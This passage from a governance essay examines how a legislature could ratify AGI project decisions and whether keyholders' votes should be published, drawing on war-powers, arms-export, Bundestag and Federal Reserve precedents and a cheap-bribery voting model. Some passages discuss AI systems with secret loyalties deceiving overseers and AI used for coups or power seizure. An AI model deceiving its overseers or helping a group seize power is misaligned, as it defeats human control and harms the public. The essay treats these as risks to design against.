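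The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has tested the procedure. Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the deadline fell on 1 May. That day he told congressional leaders that hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since 7 April. American ships were still blockading Iranian ports. CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued the day before that a ceasefire pauses or stops the clock. Fox News' *Congress ignores key deadline as Republicans ready 'restraint' on Trump's war* (2026) reports that members of Congress were at home when the deadline passed.

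From then on, the lapse rule worked like a disapproval rule, and opponents of the war had to find the votes to end it. The House passed a concurrent resolution on 3 June, on its fourth attempt of the year according to The Week's *Will US Congress's rebuke of Trump affect the Iran war at all?* (2026). The Senate agreed by 50 votes to 48 on 23 June, 115 days after the first strikes. Nine earlier votes had failed, according to Alacaci (2026) in *US Senate adopts War Powers Resolution directing end to Iran hostilities*. Congress had never before used a concurrent resolution to order an end to a war, as DeCamp (2026) notes in *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*. The White House said the measure had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

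The truce collapsed in early July and American strikes resumed. The Straits Times' *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers* reports that the House voted 214–208 for another resolution on 23 July, and that the Senate blocked a similar one 49–47 within hours. Gregory Meeks, the leading Democrat on the House foreign affairs committee, proposed making the Speaker sue the president. In early September the war was continuing and Meeks was still waiting, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'* (2026). Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, sees no straightforward way to end the conflict, even after the Democrats' victory in November.

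The June votes show how much the form matters. The resolution won 50 votes in the Senate and 215 in the House. Overriding a veto with the same members voting would have required 66 and 282. But under an enforceable rule of prior approval, those votes would have been enough to stop the war, since the war's supporters had a majority in neither chamber.

A lapse rule for AGI would need a better trigger than "hostilities", since a project could just as easily dispute whether it had "deployed" a "new" model. Bridgeman notes that remote cyber operations can escape the War Powers Resolution altogether, and these are among the most dangerous things an AGI could do. A trigger that outsiders can measure, such as the amount of computing power in use, would be harder to dispute. The project would also need a way to make the activity stop on day 60, such as access permissions that expire unless someone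 outside the executive renews them.

### Arms sales and nuclear exports

The president must notify Congress of large arms sales 30 days before making a formal offer, or 15 days if the buyer is a NATO member or another close ally. Congress can block the sale only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. As of 2025, Congress had never blocked a sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto.

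The president can skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. In May 2019 the Trump administration did so for 22 arms sales worth about $8 billion, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed resolutions against some of the sales, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. No one outside the executive branch had to approve the emergency declaration, so the president could use it whenever he expected to lose in Congress.

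Informal review has had more effect. Before formal notification, the State Department shows proposed sales to the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees, and it usually waits if one of them objects. Senator Robert Menendez, who chaired the Senate committee, held up the sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey this way for years. His case also illustrates the risk of giving one person a veto. In 2024 a jury convicted him of taking bribes, and prosecutors said he had used his influence over military aid and sales to Egypt in return.

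The US Atomic Energy Act subjects agreements to export civilian nuclear technology to one of two forms of congressional review. An agreement that meets all of the Act's non-proliferation conditions takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a law blocking it. An agreement that needs an exemption takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. By 2025 Congress had not blocked any agreement by law, though President Bush withdrew one with Russia in 2008 after the war in Georgia made approval unlikely. The agreement with India needed an exemption, and Congress approved it three weeks after Bush submitted it. Prior approval can therefore fit within the several weeks available for deciding whether to release a model.

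A similar two-track law could govern AGI. A deployment that passed every safety test could go ahead after a waiting period unless the legislature objected, while one that needed an exemption could not proceed until the legislature approved it. The burden of winning votes would then fall on whoever wanted to depart from the rules.

### Germany's parliamentary army

Germany has used prior approval for three decades. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to send armed forces into operations abroad. A 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government's request must state the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, duration and cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. It can also withdraw its consent later, and the government must then bring the troops home.

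For small, low-intensity military deployments, the German government can circulate its request to the Bundestag in writing. The request counts as approved unless a parliamentary group or 5% of members ask for a full debate within seven days. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must inform the Bundestag and request consent without delay, and must end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses. In August 2021, the Bundestag approved Germany's evacuation flights from Kabul nine days after they had begun.

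Ordinary approval can also be quick. The German government decided on 1 December 2015 to join the campaign against Islamic State in Syria, and the Bundestag consented on 4 December. But approval is quick partly because the government has a majority. The Bundestag has voted on well over a hundred requests and has refused none. In 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined a vote on sending troops to the war on terror with a vote of confidence, which he won with two votes more than he needed. Combining them meant that members of his coalition could reject the deployment only by bringing down their own government.

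A ratification rule can restrain a government even if the legislature never refuses a request, because the government may avoid asking for what it expects to lose. Governments rarely misjudge this, but Britain's did in August 2013, when the House of Commons voted 285–272 against military action in Syria. David Cameron dropped the plan, although no statute required him to. His successor, Theresa May, ordered strikes on Syrian targets in 2018 without asking the Commons first.

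German governments have sometimes avoided the vote too. In 2003 the government let German crews serve on NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war without asking the Bundestag. The Constitutional Court ruled only in 2008 that the government should have asked. In 2011 armed German soldiers evacuated people from Libya, and the government never sought the Bundestag's approval. The court accepted this in 2015 because the operation had finished before the Bundestag could have considered it.

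An exception that waives the vote once an emergency action has ended would be very dangerous for AGI, because the most harmful actions could be over within hours. A better emergency clause would require a vote on the conduct of everyone involved even after the action has ended, and would withdraw the emergency power until the vote took place.

### Notice to a small cleared committee

Covert action is the main American precedent for requiring the executive to notify the legislature. The president must approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, he may tell only the Gang of Eight: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

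None of the eight congressional leaders notified of a covert operation can stop it, and presidents have delayed notifying them. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered that Congress not be told. Legislators learned of the sales about ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. Congress tightened the law in 1991 but did not set a fixed number of days for notification.

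Being notified of a decision can also make legislators responsible for something they cannot assess. After a briefing on a secret surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof that he had objected. A committee briefed in secret on an AGI decision would need its own technical staff and some power to delay the decision while it took advice.

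### Nuclear first use

Nuclear first use resembles the hardest AGI decisions more closely than arms sales do. One person can order an irreversible act, and requiring others to agree might cause delay or reveal the plan. In a 1984 article in *Foreign Policy*, Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, argued that a president who used nuclear weapons first in a conventional war would usurp Congress's power to declare war. Because Congress could hardly debate such a plan in public, he proposed requiring the consent of a congressional committee.

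Stone's committee would be small enough to meet secretly and at short notice, and unlike the Gang of Eight, it would have a veto. *Chadha*, decided a year before Stone's proposal, makes that veto hard to defend. If both chambers together cannot bind the executive without presenting a measure to the president, a committee presumably can't either. Supporters can answer that Congress would be using its own power over war and had only chosen a small body to act for it. But Congress had also created the power to suspend deportations, and the Court did not let it attach a veto to that power.

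Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu avoid this problem in a bill they first introduced in 2016. It would forbid a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The whole Congress would approve the strike in advance, so *Chadha* is no obstacle. Markey and Lieu have reintroduced the bill several times, but neither chamber has passed it.

The bill does not restrict retaliation once the president determines that an enemy has launched a nuclear strike. This weakens opponents' objection that the process would be too slow for a president who may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. The objection is stronger when an enemy appears to be about to launch, since a public debate would give the enemy a reason to launch sooner. Some opponents also say the bill would weaken deterrence by making American threats less believable. Others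 argue that the choice of weapons in a war belongs to the president as commander in chief, to which supporters reply that using nuclear weapons in effect starts a different war.

The distinction between first use of nuclear weapons and retaliation also applies to AGI. Keyholders could be free to contain an incident or defend against an attack, but required to get a legislature's consent before starting an offensive operation. However, a project might describe an attack as defence, just as an executive might justify first use by claiming that an enemy was about to strike.

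The analogy is also weaker because a president's nuclear order passes through military officers, while an AGI project might have no equivalent people left. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the American nuclear forces, told a Senate hearing in 2017 that the officers would refuse an illegal order. If Congress banned first use, their refusal would enforce the ban. Without such people, a law governing an AGI project would need some technical means of enforcement.

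### What AI authors and lawmakers ask for

Writers on AI mostly want legislatures to be able to see what AI projects are doing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a small group could use AI to seize a state, recommends that legislative committees and courts oversee any centralised project, ideally together with allied nations. AI projects would give several legislators from every major party information about capabilities, who uses them and for what, and the model specification. If a capability were too dangerous to make public, those outside the project should still get the same level of access as the head of state. The report also suggests that regulation could require approval before certain dangerous developments, but it does not assign that approval to a legislature.

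Forethought's 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes in more detail how Congress would learn of abuse. The government would have to log its use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a special court or to congressional committees, and national security whistleblowers could speak to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, would get more capacity to examine national security uses. For a project run by the government, the post suggests sunset clauses, under which all of the project's legal authority would lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed it.

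The post also proposes putting a clause on AI in one of the bills for the military and the intelligence agencies. Congress passes few laws, but it has to pass these bills every year, so the clause would have a better chance there than on its own. A sunset clause could follow the same annual cycle, so that legislators would already be working on a bill when the project's authority came up for renewal.

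OpenAI wants democratic institutions to set the pace of AI development but would give them little control over any single release. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block a deployment. If it missed its statutory deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Arms sales also go ahead by default if no one objects in time, but here even a timely objection would not stop the release. The proposal's only real prohibition would keep unevaluated frontier systems off government devices.

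In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the stricter Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they took part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within about a year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would thus decide on the system of control and leave decisions about individual models to the department.

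The FRONTIER Act and the bills that would require developers to adopt a risk framework also give Congress no vote on whether a particular model may be trained or released. Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board that would get its authority from Congress, and she also points to existing channels for oversight. The Defense Department already has to send Congress its inspector general's findings twice a year and publish them, without sensitive material, within 60 days. She suggests a special inspector general for an AGI project because ordinary auditors would probably lack the expertise.

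Extending these proposals to ratification would be a new step, and in an international project it would raise the question of whose legislature decides. One answer is to follow Denmark, where ministers seek a mandate from a parliamentary committee before important votes in the Council of the European Union and may proceed unless parties with a majority of seats object. Each founding state of a nine-member AGI project could bind its own representative in this way, without waiting for nine parliaments to agree on a common text.

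### Objections and replies

The objection that legislators follow their party has the most support in the record. Only four House Republicans voted for the Iran resolution in June, and only four for its successor in July. Keyholders chosen by a president would often face a legislature controlled by his own party. Forethought answers that an opposition victory gives Congress a reason to oversee the president more closely, and such a change is about to happen. But that helps only half the time, and a project could take its most important steps in the other half. A stronger remedy would be to require some opposition votes for the gravest decisions, though the opposition could then delay a sound decision to win unrelated concessions.

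Secrecy is a reason to use a committee, but the full legislature can still vote. Members can debate in public whether to allow a type of deployment while experts examine its technical details in private. The full legislature could approve a project's limits in advance, as the Bundestag does when it sets the maximum number of troops for a military deployment abroad, and a committee with security clearance could check that the project stays within them.

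Most legislators lack the expertise to judge a safety case, but they can rely on specialists, as they do when they vote on nuclear exports and medicines. Congress had its own specialists in the Office of Technology Assessment until it defunded the office in 1995, and Forethought suggests bringing it back. The executive currently has an advantage because a recent executive order gives parts of the government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their release to other trusted partners. A legislature that had to ratify a release would need the same access.

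Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, argues that new laws will not control an executive that uses superintelligence unless legislators and judges also use AI to expand their oversight, with humans still in charge. AI could read millions of log entries and point staff to the few that matter, but members would still need time to question witnesses, bargain and vote. Forethought warns that AI systems may have secret loyalties to the people who built them, so a legislature that borrowed its assistant from the project under review might be deceived by the same system as the keyholders. The legislature would need a system from another developer, but if development were centralised in a single project, there might be none of comparable ability.

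Lobbyists would try to influence a legislature that had the power to ratify key decisions. Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million to spend on elections. Such spending can influence many legislators at once, so a legislature's size gives less protection than it appears to. But this influence is easier to detect than pressure on nine keyholders, because American law requires public disclosure of much lobbying and campaign spending.

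Legislatures can act much faster than the American record suggests. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, and within about two and a half hours 190 members of the National Assembly had voted unanimously to end it. The constitution obliged him to comply, and he did before dawn. But to vote, members had to get past soldiers and police around the building. Forethought points out that several commanders had refused orders. If machines loyal to Yoon had surrounded the building instead, the Assembly might not have been able to vote.

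### Which form fits which decision

A halt should never need a legislature's approval; notice within a day or two, followed by an inquiry, is enough. Keyholders could delegate urgent offensive actions only if the delegation lapses within hours or days and the legislature votes even when the action is already over. That vote could punish a completed cyberattack or deter future ones, but not undo it.

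Germany's simplified procedure best suits decisions to resume work, start a larger run or widen permissions. A security-cleared committee would receive the safety case, and the step would go ahead after seven days unless a fixed share of its members asked for a full vote. Under *Chadha*, an American version could not give those members a veto. Congress could instead pass a law that lengthens the waiting period when they object, though the courts have not tested such a rule for AI.

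Releasing weights is irreversible, so legislative approval is useful only if it comes first. A deployment that the project can switch off could proceed in stages under a lapse rule, with permissions that expire. Several weeks are available for these decisions, which is enough for a legislature with a fixed timetable, as the vote on India showed, but not for one that can postpone a vote indefinitely.

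Prior approval by the legislature works best for changes to the model specification and to the rules on who holds the keys. These changes can wait months, need little secrecy, and raise political questions that legislators are competent to decide, such as whether a model should obey the president or the law.

Ratification protects best against collusion. Six keyholders who want to use an AGI for themselves would have to explain the plan to several hundred legislators, or openly break the law by not asking. Ratification also makes bribery and threats harder, unless one committee chair holds the power to consent. It protects much less against packing, because the party that fills the keyholders' seats may also control the legislature. If the legislature approved nine in ten of the steps that captured keyholders tried to force, ratification would prevent only one in ten. It does just as little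 against manipulation if legislators read the same briefing as the keyholders, so Forethought's logs, auditors and whistleblower channels matter even where a legislature has a vote.

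## Publishing how each keyholder voted

Some decisions are too urgent to wait for ratification, but a project can publish its keyholders' votes after it has acted. None of the AI proposals described above includes this step, so the arguments for and against it rely on theories of voting and on what happened when central banks and parliaments became more open.

### What people could do with a voting record

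If people learn only that the project released a model, they know that at least six of the nine keyholders agreed, but any of the nine can claim to have opposed it. If the project publishes names, a German voter can see whether Germany's keyholder approved the release and, if he did, blame the government that appointed him. Whoever can remove keyholders can then dismiss those who agreed and keep the rest.

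A record also makes collusion easier to notice, because without names nobody outside the project would know that the same keyholders kept voting together. Suppose the keyholders split six to three on five occasions and the same six win each time. If all 84 possible groups of six were equally likely each time, the chance of that would be about one in 50 million. But keyholders who share an outlook will often vote together without colluding, as judges and legislators do, so a stable bloc is only a reason to investigate.

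Publishing votes does little against manipulation, because the record doesn't show whether keyholders were deceived. It could even help a briber, who could check whether the keyholders voted as he paid them to.

### How a briber could buy nine keyholders for nine dollars

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that bribing a whole committee can cost almost nothing, even less than bribing one person, if the briber can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

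Suppose an outsider wants the project to release a dangerous model, which requires yes votes from six of the nine keyholders. All nine think the release would be a mistake, and none would agree to it for less than v, say $10 million. Buying six votes outright would cost $60 million. Instead, the briber promises each keyholder $1 for voting yes, plus $10 million if that vote is decisive, meaning that exactly six people vote yes. The table shows what one keyholder gains or loses, counting the harm of the release as a $10 million loss.

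| How many of the other eight vote yes | If this keyholder votes no | If this keyholder votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | No release: $0 | No release: gains $1 |
| Five | No release: $0 | Release: loses $10 million, receives $10,000,001, gains $1 |
| Six or more | Release: loses $10 million | Release: loses $10 million, gains $1 |

In every row, voting yes leaves the keyholder a dollar better off, so he votes yes whatever he expects the others to do. The others reason the same way, and all nine vote yes. No single vote is decisive, because the release would still have eight without it. The briber pays $9 in total, and each keyholder accepts a $10 million loss in return for $1. A single ruler with the same opinion of the release would have demanded $10 million.

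Promising one another to vote no wouldn't protect the keyholders, since each would gain a dollar by breaking the promise. They would need a binding contract, or a relationship long enough for each to fear the others' retaliation. This poses a dilemma for anyone designing the group, because the trust that would help keyholders resist a briber would also help them conspire.

The briber needs to make the offer to only seven of the nine keyholders. The vote is then seven to two, still nobody is decisive, and the published record looks like an ordinary disagreement. If he wants to prevent a shutdown, he needs only five refusals, one more than the four needed to block it.

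The offer works only if the briber can find out whether exactly six people agreed and who they were. A keyholder who doubts that he can has no reason to trust the promise. If outsiders learn only the outcome, the best the briber can do is promise to pay chosen keyholders if the release goes ahead. To be sure of six votes, he must then offer six people more than v each, so the price returns to about $60 million. Publishing the count without names gives protection somewhere between the two. In a 2004 draft of the article, Dal Bó notes that a briber could in theory base cheap offers on the count alone, but that these offers are complicated and less reliable.

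The scheme also fails when all nine keyholders must agree. Every yes vote is then decisive, so the briber owes each keyholder v, or $90 million in total. But unanimity is a poor general rule because it makes it too easy for one keyholder to block a decision.

Dal Bó suggests a less drastic rule, under which members can switch to unanimity by secret vote before they vote openly on the proposal itself. If m of the nine keyholders' secret votes are enough to switch, the briber must fully compensate 10 − m keyholders to prevent it. Setting m at four would bring the price back to $60 million. It would add little obstruction, since any four keyholders can already block a step.

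Honest keyholders have a similar effect. If two of the nine would never take a bribe, the briber can still bribe the other seven. If three would never take one, he needs all six of the others, so each one is decisive and the price rises from $7 to $60 million.

The model understates how hard the briber's task would be. He must convince people that he would pay up to $60 million on an illegal promise that no court would enforce, and he must have no rival bidding against him. A foreign government might manage this better than a company. Dal Bó offers cheap capture as one explanation for why interest groups seem to get far more from politicians than they spend on lobbying them. He cites American data in which the benefits averaged around 10,000 times the spending. But lobbying differs from bribery, and the gap has other possible explanations.

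A cruder version of the idea needs no special payment for decisive votes. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* describes how the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa bribed jurors, apparently by trying to convince each one that he had already bought the rest. A juror who believes this thinks his own vote hardly matters and will sell it for less. Threats can cost even less than bribes, because someone who threatens to hurt every keyholder who votes no doesn't have to do anything if they all give in. Like a briber, though, he needs to see how they voted.

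### When publication makes bribery more expensive

So far the keyholders have cared about the outcome but not about being seen to vote for it. Dal Bó also considers a personal penalty for voting the wrong way, such as losing office. Call it a. If votes are public, the briber has to make up for the penalty of everyone who votes yes. He needs seven of them so that nobody is decisive, which costs 7a. (If a is very large, buying exactly six people outright for 6(v + a) is cheaper.)

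If votes are secret, the price depends on what the public does after a bad decision. The briber pays 6v if the public punishes nobody and 6(v + a) if it throws out the whole group. The table gives these prices with v still at $10 million and leaves out the token sums.

| Penalty for a bad vote | Public votes | Secret votes, nobody punished | Secret votes, everybody punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost nothing | $60 million | $60 million |
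| $3 million | $21 million | $60 million | $78 million |
| $10 million | $70 million | $60 million | $120 million |
| $60 million | $420 million | $60 million | $420 million |

If the public would punish nobody when votes are secret, publication makes bribery harder once the penalty exceeds about 0.86v. If the public would remove everybody when votes are secret, the penalty has to reach 6v for publication to make bribery as hard as secrecy does. This second threshold is v times the number of votes required, so it is 2v in Dal Bó's own example of a committee of three with two votes needed. Even if bribery costs the same either way, publishing the votes lets people remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones.

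Dal Bó concludes that votes should stay secret unless the pressure on individual members is both strong and well informed. An expert appointed as a keyholder for a long term may have little to fear from the public, so the pressure would be weak. It would also be badly informed if people could not judge a safety case. They might then punish a keyholder for a sound refusal that deprived them of a useful product.

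A rich government could also bribe the public instead of the keyholder. In a nine-state project, the United States could promise each ally cheaper access to AGI if that ally's vote proved decisive. Voters in the allied countries would then want their keyholders to agree, and would no longer punish them for a bad vote.

Dal Bó thinks central banks follow roughly the right pattern. When he wrote, the European Central Bank kept votes secret to protect its board members, who represent countries or areas, from pressure at home. The Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve published theirs. Nine keyholders appointed by nine governments would resemble the European Central Bank's board, while a board of technical experts appointed by one country would be closer to the other three.

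### Votes cast to protect a reputation

Even without bribes, keyholders who know that others are watching may vote for whatever makes them look competent. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) summarises the theory that publicity gives experts a reason to work harder but also a reason to distort what they report. Prat (2005) showed that experts who are unsure of their own ability tend to conform more when others can see what they do.

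A made-up example shows why. Suppose informed people put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 20%. A competent keyholder who studies the evidence reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time, and an incompetent one 50% of the time. A keyholder who is equally likely to be either, and doesn't know which he is, concludes that the model is dangerous. He should then put the chance of danger at 37%, which is easily high enough to justify refusing.

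If he votes no in public, though, observers who take his vote at face value will lower their estimate of the chance that he is competent from 50% to 34%. If he votes yes, they will raise it to 60%. This is because the unpopular conclusion is usually wrong, so competent keyholders reach it less often than incompetent ones. He should expect to gain from conforming even if everyone later learns whether the model was dangerous, because observers' estimate would then average 47% after a yes and 34% after a no.

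Levy (2007) found that experts who know how good they are go against the expected view more often when others can see their votes, because doing so shows confidence. She also found that members who vote in secret lean towards the outcome that the voting rule favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, they vote against it more often than they would in public. A six-of-nine rule for releasing models is meant to favour caution, so publishing the votes might undo some of its effect.

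### Evidence from the Federal Reserve and the Swiss upper house

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, provided an unusual test of these theories. It has 19 members, of whom 12 vote at a time. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed that the tapes were erased afterwards. In October 1993, when a congressman put pressure on the Fed, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they expected publication.

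Ellen Meade and David Stasavage were the first to use this accident, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). For the years 1989 to 1997, they coded whether each member voiced disagreement with the interest rate Chairman Alan Greenspan proposed. They explain in *The cost of central bank transparency* that members disagreed aloud less often after 1993, even accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts, but that members' votes did not change in the same way. The Fed had published votes all along, so this is what one would expect if the transcripts caused the change in the discussion.

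Hansen and colleagues studied a longer record of 149 meetings from August 1987 to January 2006, about 5.5 million words in total. They used software that sorts text by topic to measure what each member talked about. After 1993, meetings became more scripted, with less back-and-forth and more use of numbers. Because the economy also changed over those years, the researchers compared newer members with more experienced ones, who should have reacted less because their reputations were already settled.

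When the committee discussed the state of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, the newer members began to cover more topics and cite more figures. When it discussed what to do, they began to interrupt less, keep to fewer topics and use less dissenting language. Hansen and colleagues also measured members' influence by whether others later took up their choice of topics. By this measure the newer members became more influential, particularly on Greenspan, which suggests that better preparation mattered at least as much as the loss of frankness.

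In *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, Gardner and Woolley (2017) dispute the cause. They read transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and found that leadership affected members' deliberations more than transparency did. In a before-and-after comparison, a chairman's growing authority can easily look like an effect of publication. The comparison by experience is less prone to that error, but it shows only how newcomers changed relative to their colleagues.

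The Fed's experience is mainly evidence about publishing debates, since its votes were public both before and after 1993. The Swiss upper house provides more direct evidence about publishing votes. It voted by show of hands until 2014, when it switched to electronic voting and began to publish named results for some votes. Benesch, Bütler and Hofer (2018) compared its members with those of the lower house, whose votes were already public, and found that upper-house members followed their party's line more closely after the change. The change made it easier for both voters and party leaders to monitor them. Publishing keyholders' votes might likewise make packing more effective, because a president who had filled six seats could check that all six obeyed.

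Publication can also push the real discussion into private talks before the vote. Hansen and colleagues quote a former Fed governor who recalled that the chairman used to visit the other governors separately in the week before a meeting and explain which way he was leaning. They doubt that such talks explain their results, because the results are stronger for the regional bank presidents alone, most of whom work far from Washington. Nine keyholders in regular contact could settle matters beforehand more easily than those presidents could, and then publish a unanimous vote from which outsiders would learn nothing.

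### What to publish, when and to whom

Short of full publication, a project could publish keyholders' reasons without their names, as the Fed did before 1993, when its short accounts of meetings did not attribute remarks to anyone. It could also give the names only to a committee of legislators with security clearance.

| What the project discloses | What a briber can reward | Whom the public can punish |
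|---|---|---|
| Named votes at once | Decisive votes, for token sums | Individual keyholders |
| Named votes after a delay | Decisive votes, if keyholders trust him to pay later | Individual keyholders, if it is not too late |
| Outcome and reasons, without names | Only the outcome | Only the whole group |
| Outcome alone | Only the outcome | Only the whole group, and with less to judge it by |
| Named votes to a cleared committee | Only the outcome, unless somebody leaks | Individual keyholders, if the committee acts |

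Delaying publication helps when publishing immediately would reveal a security operation or a weakness the project has not yet repaired. Delay also makes a briber's promise in the decisive-vote offer harder to believe, though it doesn't remove the offer, since he can wait for the names before he pays. A five-year delay like the Fed's would be useless for AGI. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double 15 times in five years, and keyholders who have already used an AGI to seize power will not care if their votes are published. A delay of a few weeks or months after the operation ends or the project repairs the weakness is more sensible.

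Publishing the keyholders' reasons without their names lets outside experts check the argument and lets a dissenter object without becoming a target. But six keyholders who want to hide a corrupt motive can write a respectable justification that none of them would have to defend personally.

Disclosing the votes only to a cleared committee hides them from outside bribers while still making each keyholder answer to somebody. This fails if the committee belongs to the same party as the president who appointed the keyholders, so opposition members should also see how each keyholder voted. It also fails if one legislator sells the information.

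Secret voting also has to hide the votes from spies. Dal Bó notes that if a briber can learn the votes through a spy, open voting is strictly better, because secrecy then keeps the votes only from the public. Harris and Harris argue that the American AI supply chain is highly exposed to espionage, partly because data centres rely on Chinese-made components that an adversary could compromise. A project that cannot protect its deliberations from spies should assume that a hostile government knows how its keyholders voted.

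Publishing each keyholder's vote immediately suits changes to the model specification and to the rules on who holds the keys, because voters can understand whether a keyholder agreed to make a model obey one person. Their pressure on that keyholder is therefore more likely to be well informed. When a decision depends on a technical safety case, it seems safer to publish the reasons but tell only a committee how each keyholder voted. After a halt, only the fact that it happened needs to be disclosed immediately, and the names can be published once the danger has passed.

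### Signatures that show or hide who agreed

Whether anyone can tell who agreed may depend on the cryptography. In an ordinary multi-signature, each keyholder signs an order with a separate private key. The system checks the signatures against a list of nine public keys and carries out the order once it has six valid signatures. Anyone who sees the signatures can tell whose they are.

A threshold signature uses one public key for the whole group. Each keyholder has a share of the matching private key, like in the secret sharing described earlier, but the group never has to reassemble the key. Six keyholders each use their share to compute part of a signature, and software combines the parts. The combined signature proves that at least six keyholders took part, but it doesn't have to show which of the 84 possible groups of six signed.

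Hidden signatures are less private than a secret ballot, because the computer that combines the parts may record where each came from, and a keyholder could keep a copy of his own part to show a briber. Voters in an election mark their ballots alone in a booth and leave without proof of how they voted. Neither type of signature records refusals, so a keyholder who says no looks the same as one who didn't respond. A project that wants a full voting record must also collect signed refusals.

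Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo described a compromise in 2022, a threshold signature that hides the signers from the public but lets whoever holds a separate tracing key identify them. A committee with security clearance could hold the tracing key. The project has to choose the type of signature before it sets up its keys, because nobody can later identify the signers from a signature that doesn't record who they are.

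### Open research and open votes

Writers on AI have argued much more about whether to publish research than about whether to publish keyholders' votes. The two decisions are separate, though easy to confuse. A project could publish its research and keep its votes secret, or do the reverse.

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues for openness. It defines AGI strictly, as a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. Its author expects a company to keep such a system secret for months, leaving a few dozen people to judge whether it is safe. The author proposes that companies publish their best internal test scores and their safety cases, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. The author accepts that "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions, but a wider range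 of people would inform those decisions.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence (also called Plan A), goes further. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, nearly all code, experiments and training runs at frontier projects would be public, while the model weights and some of the data would stay locked in the data centres. Outsiders could check whether a company had trained a model to be secretly loyal to its owners, and companies would have less reason to race for algorithms that their rivals would see immediately. Chatham House also treats openness as a remedy for centralised control of AI.

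The main argument for secrecy is that leaked algorithms would help rivals running hidden projects. The Plan A team roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% if auditors published edited reports, and 14% if researchers had to stay inside a sealed site. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the team's estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips and that a hidden project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The team therefore worries more about bad regulation than about leaks, but leaks would matter much more if inspections were less thorough.

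Supporters of openness add that secrecy often fails against the people it is meant to stop. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, kept its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. But Plan A's team admits that if companies had to publish all their safety research, they might avoid work that could embarrass them, and that leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the plan. A METR staff member supports it in *Total research transparency would be nice* but calls it "a very tall order", because companies would lose valuable secrets and the US would give up part of its lead over China. Still, she found the current arrangement frustrating, because METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance and for months only a few of its staff could discuss the answers.

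Making research open does not determine who makes decisions about it or how. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would let everyone see a dangerous experiment but has no procedure for deciding whether to ban it, so the American and Chinese leaders would have to bargain and threaten each other. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. A voting rule for keyholders could provide some of that structure, but the project would still have to decide whether to publish the votes.

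Open research would still make it safer to publish votes, because Dal Bó's condition for publishing them is that the public can tell a good vote from a bad one. If the research stayed secret, people could see how the keyholders voted but couldn't judge whether they voted well, while a briber could check that they had voted as agreed.

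## Term limits and rotation of keyholders

Term limits and rotation make bribery harder by cutting short the relationships between keyholders and potential bribers. Even a briber who can check how a keyholder voted has to convince the keyholder that he will pay, which is easier if the two have dealt with each other for years. But every departure creates a vacancy, and whoever appoints the replacements can pack the group with allies.

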